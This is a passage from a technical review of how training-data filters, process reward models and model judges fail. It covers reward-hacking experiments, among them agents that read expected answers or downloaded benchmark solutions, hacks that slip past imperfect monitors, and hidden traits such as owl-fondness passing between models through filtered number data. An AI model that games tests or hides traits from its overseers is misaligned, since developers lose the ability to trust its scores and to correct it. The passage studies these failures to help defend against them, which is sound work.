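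Other developers have replaced part of the process with on-policy distillation, in which a student model generates its own responses and a teacher model scores every token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses it in place of a mixed reinforcement-learning stage, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a version that works without a verifier.

### Correct answers with flawed reasoning

It is easy to audit whether an answer check accepts only correct answers, but the check can still accept solutions with flawed reasoning. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, sampled 2,000 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and had Claude look for mistakes in those that reached the right answer. Claude found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of them.

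They then ranked the correct solutions by the average score that a process reward model gave to their steps, and dropped the lower half. This removed 65.88% of the flawed solutions and left 34.12%. For every 1,000 solutions with the right answer, the figures work out as follows:

| | Sound | Flawed | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct answers | 737 | 263 | 26% |
| Kept half | 410 | 90 | 18% |
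| Dropped half | 327 | 173 | 35% |

Almost a fifth of the kept solutions still had flawed reasoning. Dropping half of the solutions at random would have removed 50% of the flawed ones, and a perfect ranking would have removed all of them. The process reward model did better than chance, but it also removed 44% of the sound solutions, and it kept sound solutions only 1.6 times as often as flawed ones.

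Even this modest filter helped in online training. With a method that trains only on successes, sampling eight solutions per problem gave an average score of 37.8 on mathematics tests, and using the process reward model to choose four of the eight gave 39.3. Adding the process reward model's scores directly to the reward in GRPO was worse than leaving them out (47.3% against 49.9% for the 7-billion-parameter model), because the policy learned to pad its solutions with repetitive steps that scored well. Ye and colleagues did not test the filter in one round of offline training.

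### How process reward models get their labels

People can label every step of a solution, but this is slow and expensive. The usual automatic method is to give a language model the solution up to and including a given step, have it complete the solution several times, and check the final answers. The step's *soft* label is the share of completions that reach the right answer. Its *hard* label is "good" if at least one does.

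Solution 3 to the pencil problem goes wrong at "60 − 18 = 48". A model continuing from there might get 8, find that 6 × 8 + 18 is 66 instead of 60, go back and arrive at 7. That single success is enough for the wrong subtraction to get a hard label of "good". If the model recovers in 20% of completions, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 83%.

Drawing more completions makes a wrong step more likely to get a good label. If the model recovers from the wrong step in 5% of completions, the step gets a good label 34% of the time with eight completions and 96% of the time with 64. The opposite error occurs on hard problems. If the model can finish a correct partial solution only 10% of the time, all eight completions fail 43% of the time, and the correct step gets a bad label.

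*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels with human labels. The two agreed on only 61% to 67% of steps, depending on which of seven models wrote the completions. Agreement was lower with the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, than with a mathematics model with 1.5 billion. Xie and colleagues then had another language model find completions that explicitly corrected the step being labeled, and counted those as failures. This raised agreement to between 67% and 71%, so about three labels in ten were still wrong.

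Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, argue that labels of this kind measure the chance of later success, not whether the step is correct. They train a process reward model from final answers alone, on the principle that a solution is wrong if and only if at least one of its steps is wrong. But checking the final answer misses flawed reasoning that reaches a correct answer, so their training labels miss it too.

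### Accuracy on harder problems and other models' outputs

ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on correct ones. These are scores that Xie and colleagues report for three process reward models with 7 billion parameters:

| Process reward model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
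|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on uncorrected hard labels | 48.7 | 32.5 | 20.6 | 19.9 |
| Trained on corrected labels, refined over several rounds | 77.9 | 64.6 | 44.1 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 |

Every model does worse as the problems get harder from left to right. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the main process reward model in Ye and colleagues' experiments, locates the first error in 72% of flawed GSM8K solutions but only 55% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions. A filter that rejects any solution with a flagged step would do somewhat better, since it correctly rejects a flawed solution even if the flag is on the wrong step. But on harder problems the filter is less accurate and good solutions are rarer, and both reduce its precision.

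Ye and colleagues provide indirect evidence about outputs from a different model. Their process reward model was trained on data from the Qwen family. When they added its scores to the reward of a Llama model, average accuracy fell by 7.9 points, compared with 2.6 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Using the scores only to select among the Llama model's correct solutions raised accuracy by 1.8 points, but using them to select among its incorrect solutions as well left it slightly worse than plain GRPO. This suggests that the process reward model was less reliable on Llama's solutions, though the Llama and Qwen models also differed in size and ability.

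These process reward models are small and no longer recent. *K2-Horizon* tests the strongest current models on MathErrataBench, a set of 200 research preprints with 717 known mathematical issues, most of them based on corrections in later versions of the preprints. GPT-6 Astra found 77% of the issues, including 45 of the 47 serious ones, while the next best of the 11 models found 54%. On average, the models found 53% of broken proof steps. The test does not penalise false alarms, and GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 issues per paper, compared with two to seven for the others. Its score therefore shows that it misses few serious errors, but does not measure how many sound proofs it would reject as a filter.

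### When the auditor is also a model

The figure of 26.28% is a measurement of Claude's verdicts. If Claude flags a share $s$ of flawed solutions and wrongly flags a share $e$ of sound ones, the true share of flawed solutions is

$$p=\frac{0.2628-e}{s-e}$$

If the judge caught most flawed solutions but also flagged some sound ones ($s=0.9$, $e=0.15$), 15% of the solutions would be flawed. If it missed half of the flawed solutions and rarely flagged sound ones ($s=0.5$, $e=0.02$), the figure would be 51%. Ye and colleagues caution that auditing with Claude cannot fully replace careful human judgement. Rao and colleagues found that language-model judges caught far fewer bad solutions than mathematicians did, which suggests that the true figure may be higher than 26%, but they used different judges and problems.

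The 65.88% figure is also uncertain. It overstates how well the filter works if Claude and the process reward model miss the same kinds of mistake, but understates how well it works if Claude's errors are unrelated to the process reward model's scores, because some solutions counted as flawed are sound.

Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. Moshkov and colleagues entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad with a system that chose its proofs using panels of model verifiers. The system's own verifiers scored its six proofs at about 32 points out of 42, and a separate jury of models gave them about the same total. The official graders gave 30, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. The whole difference came from those two problems, and Moshkov and colleagues attribute it to a blind spot that the two groups of models share.

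Model judges can also audit program checks. The K2 Team ran its released model 712 times on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and 500 runs passed. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the passing runs and flagged 24 of them (4.8%) as reward hacking, all on 10 of the 89 tasks. In eight of the flagged runs, the agent had read the expected answer in the task's setup files, and in four it had downloaded the benchmark's own solution. These were test runs, not training data, but a developer filtering with the same check would have kept all 24.

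*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) applies a more elaborate procedure to 3,810 passing runs. One judge classifies each run, a second tries to overturn the verdict, and a different model settles disagreements. Two authors labelled 39 runs by hand to validate the procedure. Even perfect agreement on 39 runs would be compatible with an error rate of about 7%.

Developers can make such audits easier by publishing the filter. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) prints the full prompt for its filter, a language model that reads each agent trajectory and decides whether to keep it. Under the prompt's rules, the model may not consult the task's private tests or the internet, so it has to judge success from the transcript alone. Anyone with labelled trajectories can run the same prompt and measure its errors.

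### A filter that did well under human audit

In *VisionFoundry*, Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of artificial images with questions and answers. They used Gemini-3-Pro to check whether each image matched a one-sentence statement of the answer, such as "The red cube is to the left of the blue sphere". They then checked by hand all 140 candidates from one production run, including the rejected ones.

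| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 99 | 10 |
| Invalid | 1 | 30 |

The learned filter had a precision of 99%, a false positive rate of 3% and a false negative rate of 9%. It was far more accurate than the process reward model in Ye and colleagues' audit, but its task was easier. It checked one visible fact rather than a chain of reasoning, and 78% of the candidates were valid before filtering. It also was not scoring a policy that had learned to exploit it, unlike the visual judge that gave games higher art scores for randomly chosen images.

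One false acceptance among 31 invalid candidates gives only a rough estimate of the false positive rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 17%.

### What an audit leaves open

A filter's measured precision applies only to the policy and mix of prompts used to measure it. If the VisionFoundry filter kept the same error rates but only 5% of candidates were valid, its precision would fall from 99% to 60%. With a false positive rate at the top of the interval, it would fall to 22%. The error rates can also change after retraining, because the new policy may make different mistakes.

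An audit also does not show how the remaining errors affect the retrained model. VisionFoundry compares a small vision model fine-tuned on 1,000 verified examples with the same model fine-tuned on 1,000 unverified ones. Verification raised scores on five benchmarks by 0.3 to 2.6 points. The paper also tests the small model itself as the filter in place of Gemini-3-Pro. The resulting data gave better scores on three of five benchmarks and worse on two, so the choice of filter made little difference to the trained model.

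An audit that checks trajectories one at a time can find every answer good and still miss a problem with the set as a whole. The 673 trajectories that passed *CacheRL*'s filter averaged 1.5 tool calls, compared with 8.1 in the developers' original training data. Some of that difference comes from a separate limit of five calls per trajectory rather than from GPT-5's scores. Training on the filtered set alone cut the rate at which the model called tools from 83% to 52%, and mixing in the original data restored it.

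A report that let outsiders judge a filter would therefore need to include:

- *What counts as good*, whether that is the final answer, the reasoning or only the format.
- *Counts by difficulty.* For prompts grouped by how often the base policy succeeds, these are the numbers of trajectories sampled and kept, and of prompts that contributed nothing.
- *Human labels for accepted and rejected trajectories*, chosen at random within each group of prompts, with new labels after each round of retraining.
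- *The auditor's own error rates*, if a model does most of the labelling, measured on trajectories that people have also labelled.
- *Features of the kept set*, such as length, number of tool calls and choice of method, compared with the original samples.
- *A matched training run* on the same number of unfiltered trajectories for the same prompts.

Auditors need to label the most rejected trajectories when good ones are rare. If 5% of the sampled solutions are good and the filter has AceMath-7B-RM's error rates, a random sample of 100 rejected solutions would contain only about two good ones, too few to estimate the false negative rate. If reference answers exist, auditors can concentrate on rejected solutions with the right final answer, which will include most of the wrongly rejected ones.

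## Experiments on unwanted behaviour that survives the filter

Unwanted behaviour can get past a filter in two ways. The filter may accept bad trajectories, such as one whose program passes its tests without solving the problem. It may also accept trajectories that reach good answers but still teach the model something bad. More accurate labels help in the first case, but they may do nothing in the second, because the labels are already right.

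Most of the experiments study *reward hacking*, or scoring well on the measured reward without doing the intended task. Others replace the unwanted behaviour with a harmless one, such as a fondness for owls.

### A small share of hacks in the training data

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a task for counting reward hacks exactly. The model has to reach a target number by combining given numbers with ordinary arithmetic, using each once. It submits its answer as a small program that comes with a test, which it can get to pass without solving the puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues also checked each answer against the original puzzle, and counted a trajectory as a hack if it passed the test but failed this check.

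The researchers sampled about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were hacks. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it occasionally did when it could not find a solution. The filter's precision was 98.8%, as high as that of any audited filter. If each hack did only as much harm as an average false positive, together they would reduce the gain from retraining by about 1%.

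Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models on the kept set and then trained them online with GRPO, using the test as the main reward. They also ran the online training without any fine-tuning first. In that case only two of eight models learned to hack, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. These are the results for five of the others:

| Model | Hacking after online training alone | Hacking after fine-tuning and online training |
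|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | little or none | over 96% |
| Qwen3-8B | little or none | over 96% |
| Qwen3-4B | little or none | under 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | little or none | under 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | little or none | near zero |

The fine-tuned models began online training with hack rates close to zero, so a test between the two stages would have given little warning. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated the fine-tuning with Qwen3-8B and measured a hack rate of 4.7% at the same point.

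It is unclear why some models resisted. Khalifa and colleagues point to differences in size, architecture and pre-training. But they fine-tuned all the weights of the smaller models and used LoRA for those with 7 or 8 billion parameters. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on to them. The training method could explain some of the apparent effect of size, but it doesn't explain the result for Llama-3.1-8B, which they also trained with LoRA.

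The hacking spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Khalifa and colleagues had another language model look for hacks among the solutions that passed the visible tests. The share it identified as hacks rose from 3% for the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 38% after both stages of training.

They then removed every hack from the kept set and repeated both stages with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The hack rate stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy they tried. This is strong evidence that the hacks in the data caused the later hacking in this model. Clean data may not always be enough, though, since two models learned to hack without seeing any examples of hacking.

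### Varying the share of hacks

Khalifa and colleagues tested how much contamination matters by building training sets of 2,000 trajectories and replacing some of the correct solutions with hacks. They fine-tuned three small models on each set, then trained them online. The table shows roughly where the hack rates levelled off.

| Hacks in the training set | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
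|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 40% | 19% |
| 10% or 20% | 80% | 45% to 52% | 45% to 52% |

With more hacks in the data, hacking also began earlier in online training. For Llama-3.2-3B, that was the only difference.

Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the share of hacks drives the effect. But every set had the same size, so a larger share also meant a larger number, and this experiment can't separate the two. A comparison with the full dataset does favour the share. Llama-3.2-3B hacked less than 20% of the time after training on 15,599 trajectories that included nearly 190 hacks, but about 80% of the time after training on 2,000 that included 100. The full dataset also contained many more correct solutions, which may have lowered the hacking rate by making the model better at the puzzles and so leaving it less to gain from hacking.

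The experiment also lacked a fine-tuning set with no hacks. This matters for Qwen2.5-3B, which hacked about 60% of the time after online training alone, more than after fine-tuning on any of the contaminated sets. For this model, training on mostly correct solutions may have reduced hacking more than the hacks in those sets increased it.

In all these runs the filter was a program check that the model could interfere with. Reward models that judge text have other weaknesses, but Khalifa and colleagues make no claim about them. The hacking also increased sharply only during online training, so a developer who retrains once offline and stops there is much less exposed to it than one who uses filtered fine-tuning to prepare a model for reinforcement learning.

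### Removing hacks with an imperfect detector

Khalifa and colleagues could remove every hack because they had an exact check of the true reward. Without one, a developer needs a detector that tells hacks from honest solutions. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, propose a detector called GRIFT, which looks at how a response would change the model in training. It works as follows:

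1. For each response, compute the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, using small LoRA add-ons in five selected layers. This gradient gives the direction in which training on the response would move the model.
2. Compress the gradient with a random projection and scale it to length 1.
3. Sort the compressed gradients into two clusters.
4. Inspect the 16 responses closest to the centre of each cluster and decide which cluster contains the hacks.
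5. Score every response by its distance from the two centres,

$$S=\frac{e^{-d_h}}{e^{-d_h}+e^{-d_n}}$$

where $d_h$ and $d_n$ are the squared distances to the centres of the hacking and non-hacking clusters. A score near 1 suggests a hack. Wang and colleagues used strong language models for the inspection in step 4, in place of a human expert.

The researchers tested GRIFT on mathematics and programming problems whose prompts leaked a hint to the answer, and on multiple-choice logic questions, which a model can answer by guessing. They trained a model online until it had begun to hack but still solved some problems properly. The model for mathematics and programming was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They then sampled responses from the trained model, kept those with right answers, chose a subset in one of three ways and fine-tuned on that subset.

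Random choice is equivalent to plain RFT with an answer check. TRACE, an older detector, cuts the reasoning short at several points to find how early the model can produce the rewarded answer. In the first two columns of results, an answer counts as correct only if it did not depend on the hint.

| | Mathematics | Programming | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtered retraining | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
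| Random choice among right answers | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Chosen by TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Chosen by GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |
| More online training instead | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |

On mathematics and logic, all three filtering methods improved the model. On programming, random choice and TRACE made it worse, although it had trained only on responses that passed the check. These two methods also made the model better at using the hint, raising its accuracy on prompts that still contained the hint from 49.5% to 54.6% with random choice and to 67.2% with TRACE.

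GRIFT was better in all three cases, but it did not undo the damage. A model that Wang and colleagues trained online without leaked hints reached 48.4% on mathematics and 36.5% on programming. Even the cleanest filtered set contained many hacks. Of the mathematics responses GRIFT selected, 88% held up when the researchers replaced the hint with a false one, compared with 71% of those TRACE selected.

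GRIFT would probably have missed the hacks in the Countdown data. Wang and colleagues found that GRIFT became less accurate once hacks made up more than 90% of the responses, because its clustering method tends to produce groups of similar size. The Countdown data, with only 1.2% hacks, is even more unbalanced, though in the other direction.

Ward and colleagues simulated a detector that misses most hacks. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on a fixed set of programming-agent trajectories from stronger models, half of which a language-model judge had labelled as hacks. The detector caught a random 20% of the hacks, so removing those lowered the share of hacks only from 50% to 44%. On 99 new tasks, the model trained on this partly filtered set hacked more than about 5% of the time, while a model trained with every hack removed hacked less often than that.

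When the prompt told the models to look for hacks, even the model trained on data with every hack filtered out hacked on about 30% of tasks, the same rate as Qwen3-32B before any training. Training on honest trajectories did not remove the model's existing capacity to hack.

Ward and colleagues' own method adds two sets of new parameters to the model. Trajectories that the detector flags can change only one of these sets, while nearly all the others change both. After training, they delete the set that learned from the flagged trajectories. The resulting model did not hack on any task when given the prompt that told it to look for hacks. Without that prompt, it hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks, as did most of the models trained in other ways. They trained one model per method, so small differences between methods mean little.

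Ward and colleagues also found that, in online training, filtering out detected hacks can leave a model that hacks almost entirely in ways the detector misses. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that hacking can emerge even when developers drop every trajectory a monitor flags.

### Honest answers that teach hacking

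*Recontextualization* means sampling responses under one prompt and then training on them as if they had been responses to another. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) sample under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and train under one that permits it. The resulting models were less likely to game coding tests or flatter the user, with no change to the scoring.

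In an earlier experiment, members of the same team did the reverse. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong, so an honest solution could not pass them all. They urged the model in a system prompt to pass every test anyway, and 28% of its solutions were hacks. The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem and kept only the honest ones, filtering first with a language-model judge and then by hand. They then fine-tuned the model on the remaining 146 solutions, without the system prompt.

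The retrained GPT-4o-mini hacked more often than before on new problems of the same type, but it hacked less often when the researchers left the system prompt in place during training. Retraining on the same 146 solutions also increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked at high rates before retraining. In every model, training without the prompt led to more hacking than training with it.

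According to the researchers, this happens because training reinforces the reasoning as well as the answer. The fine-tuning loss covers every token, and the system prompt had influenced the reasoning. Half of the kept solutions mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. In one solution, the model considered satisfying the faulty test but then wrote a correct program to return the largest of three numbers. A model trained on such text learns to consider hacking even when nothing in the prompt suggests it.

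A hypothetical example shows how this can raise hacking in one model and lower it in another. Suppose that under the encouraging prompt, a model considers hacking in 60% of its attempts and hacks in half of those. Removing the hacks leaves 70% of the attempts, and the model considered hacking in 43% of those. Now suppose that training leads two models to consider hacking at this 43% rate, but also makes each of them 40% less likely to act on the idea.

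| | Considers hacking | Hacks after considering it | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, before | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Model A, after | 43% | 30% | 13% |
| Model B, before | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Model B, after | 43% | 48% | 21% |

Model A rarely considered hacking in its reasoning before retraining, so it learns more from the kept data about considering hacks than about refraining from them. Model B already considered hacking constantly and has little left to learn except to refrain. A model that fit the kept data perfectly would never hack, because the data contain no hacks. The problem arises only if the model learns to reason about hacking more readily than it learns the restraint that follows.

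A few mislabelled hacks in the training data are unlikely to explain the whole result, because the researchers first saw the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was needed. In the version that used a judge, the dataset was small enough for them to read many of the solutions. They also searched for words that might indicate a hack, and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed.

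The explanation is less certain. Training on the programs without the reasoning would test it directly. The researchers agreed that this would be informative but had not done it. Some of the effect in GPT-4o-mini may also come from signals in the text that have no visible connection to hacking. Such signals tend not to transfer between different base models, so they are unlikely to explain the effect in GPT-4o.

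The result covers one kind of programming task, and the researchers do not think it explains why leading models hack today. But developers sometimes change the prompt between sampling and training. The second pass of STaR, for instance, included the correct answer in the prompt for sampling and left it out for training. In such cases a better outcome filter would not help. A process reward model might help if it were trained to penalise considering a hack, even when the language model rejects the idea.

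### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In *subliminal learning*, a trait passes from one model to another through data that have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. Use a system prompt to tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
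2. Discard every response that contains anything other than numbers and separators.
3. Take a copy of the same model without that system prompt, and fine-tune it on 10,000 of the remaining responses.
4. Ask this student model for its favourite animal.

The student often names cats more than it did before, although it was trained only on numbers. The filter is a programmatic check, and it works perfectly. A reward model scoring the same sequences would find nothing about cats to penalize.

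A theorem by Cloud and colleagues, which Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, summarise, makes the effect less mysterious. Suppose the student has parameters $\theta_0$ and the teacher has slightly different ones, $\theta_0+\delta$. On any given inputs, their outputs differ by about $J\delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. If the student takes one small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$. The component of this change in the teacher's direction is proportional to

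$$\langle \eta J^{\top}J\delta,\;\delta\rangle=\eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

So imitating the teacher on any inputs moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it. This derivation covers one small step and a teacher whose weights differ from the student's. It does not guarantee that a particular trait will survive a full training run on filtered samples.

When a developer retrains a model on its own samples and leaves the prompt unchanged, teacher and student are the same model, so $\delta=0$ and there is no hidden difference to pass on. The risk arises when the samples come from a differently trained or prompted copy. Repeated rounds can also create this risk. ReST-EM samples from the latest model but retrains the original one, so teacher and student differ from the second round onwards.

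### Whether the effect depends on LoRA

LoRA keeps a weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds to the original:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and limits how complicated the change can be, while $\alpha$ sets its size. Nief and colleagues repeated the number experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at many ranks. For a teacher that loved wolves, this is how often the student's answers mentioned them, compared with 8.9% before training:

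| Rank | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions wolves | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |

The effect was strongest at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and it never appeared for dolphins. With full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights freely, it did not appear for any animal.

The effect also depended on the system prompt. The rank-32 student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the default prompt used in its training, but in only 12.9% with an empty prompt. Nief and colleagues found that switching off the LoRA adapter only at the word "Qwen" in the default prompt removed most of the effect. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact of LoRA settings and context.

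Later work supports the connection between subliminal learning and LoRA, but not necessarily the description of the effect as an "artefact". According to Vo and colleagues, Blank and colleagues also found the effect reliably only in low-rank training, but regard this dependence as part of how the effect works. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports subliminal learning on seven new tasks with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the effect is not limited to the original experiments. A direct answer to Nief and colleagues would have to show the effect under full fine-tuning as well.

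There are two reasons not to dismiss the effect. Cloud and colleagues got their strongest and most consistent results with OpenAI models, using a fine-tuning service whose methods OpenAI does not disclose, so Nief and colleagues could not test their argument on those models. Also, many developers use LoRA because it costs less, so an effect that occurred only with LoRA would still matter to them. But the present evidence gives little reason to expect the effect when someone fine-tunes all the weights of an open model.

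A developer who suspects a hidden trait usually doesn't know what to test for. Egan and colleagues propose a way to find out, which uses the fact that a trait should appear in everything the teacher writes. They fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and record the change in weights each time. With $\bar\Delta$ as the average change and $S$ as the matrix that records how the changes vary between datasets, they estimate the direction of the trait as

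$$\hat u\;\propto\;S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ shrinks components along the directions in which the datasets differ, such as those for skills that only some tasks require. Moving the model far along $\hat u$ then makes it mention the trait in unrelated conversations, and removing that direction suppresses the trait with almost no loss of task performance.

The method assumes that the trait is unrelated to the tasks. This is plausible for a fondness for cats but less so for reward hacking, which is a way of getting a good score on those tasks.

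### Several generations of models

Vo and colleagues examined whether a trait fades when models train on each other's outputs in a chain. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love owls and had it write 30,000 number sequences. They kept the responses made up only of digits, spaces and punctuation, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. This copy wrote the numbers for the next one, and so on for ten generations. On questions about choosing an animal, this is how often the models' answers mentioned owls, averaged over three chains:

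| Model | Mentions owls |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0% |
| Teacher | 100% |
| Generation 1 | 55.6% |
| Generation 10 | 21.1% |

Almost half of the effect disappeared in the first step. After that, the rate fell by about a tenth of its value per generation, on average. Ten generations are too few to tell whether it would eventually reach zero.

These chains are not typical, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three for their teachers' high pass rates. Eight teachers that differed only in random seed all mentioned owls every time, but the share of their number sequences that passed the format filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In another chain, whose teacher mostly answered in words, little data passed the filter and the trait disappeared. All the chains used LoRA, so they do not show whether full fine-tuning would prevent the effect.

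Vo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Roe and colleagues, who trained chains on ordinary text that openly displayed a trait. The seven traits they tried usually faded or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

A model can also have a trait that doesn't appear in its answers. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, none of the 180 answers from the tenth generation mentioned owls. But on all 20 test questions, the models' activations still differed from the original model's in the same direction as those of the owl-loving teachers. They then took the average difference in activations between a tenth-generation model and the original, and added it to the original model's activations as it generated answers. At the strongest setting, 18.9% of the original model's answers mentioned owls, without any system prompt.

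Computing that difference requires only the retrained model and the original, so a developer could do the same for a model with an unknown history. Vo and colleagues knew to look for owls, but the developer would have to recognise the trait in the answers without knowing in advance what it was.
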